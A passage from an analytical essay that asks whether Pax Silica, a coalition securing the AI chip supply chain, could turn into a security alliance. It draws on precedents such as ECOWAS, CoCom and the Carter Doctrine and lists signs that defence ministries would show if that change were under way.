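Economic groupings occasionally take on military duties. West African governments founded ECOWAS in 1975 to promote trade, signed a mutual defence protocol in 1981 and sent troops into Liberia's civil war in 1990. But they were neighbours exposed to the same coups and rebellions, and Nigeria was willing to supply most of the soldiers. Close economic ties can also fail to prevent war, as in 1866, when several members of the German customs union fought against Prussia, its leader.

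The nearest precedent for Pax Silica is CoCom, a committee through which Western governments kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. Like Pax Silica, it rested on an informal agreement. It never became a defence pact because nearly all its members were already American allies, protected by NATO or the US treaty with Japan. Most of Pax Silica's members also have security guarantees already and don't need another.

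Poast's finding that alliance talks succeed mainly when the parties agree on whom they would fight also counts against the coalition becoming a security alliance. Its declarations do not name China, and its members would disagree about confronting China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. This complaint is about trade, but Chinese retaliation against one member could push the others closer together.

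Technology coalitions could be becoming security alliances even though their declarations are non-binding. The Carter Doctrine was only a passage in a speech, and it became credible once the United States had built a force to carry it out.

If Pax Silica becomes a security alliance, the change should be visible in what defence ministries do. An early sign would be a duty to consult when a member is attacked or blockaded, since many defence pacts contain one. Another would be a sixth working group run by defence officials, or a shared list of ports and fabs that was included in military plans. Air defences sent to guard a chip plant or data centre would be stronger evidence than any new declaration. The clearest sign would be an American promise to defend Singapore or India that was explicitly justified by the supply chain, because neither country has a defence treaty with the United States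 that could explain it.
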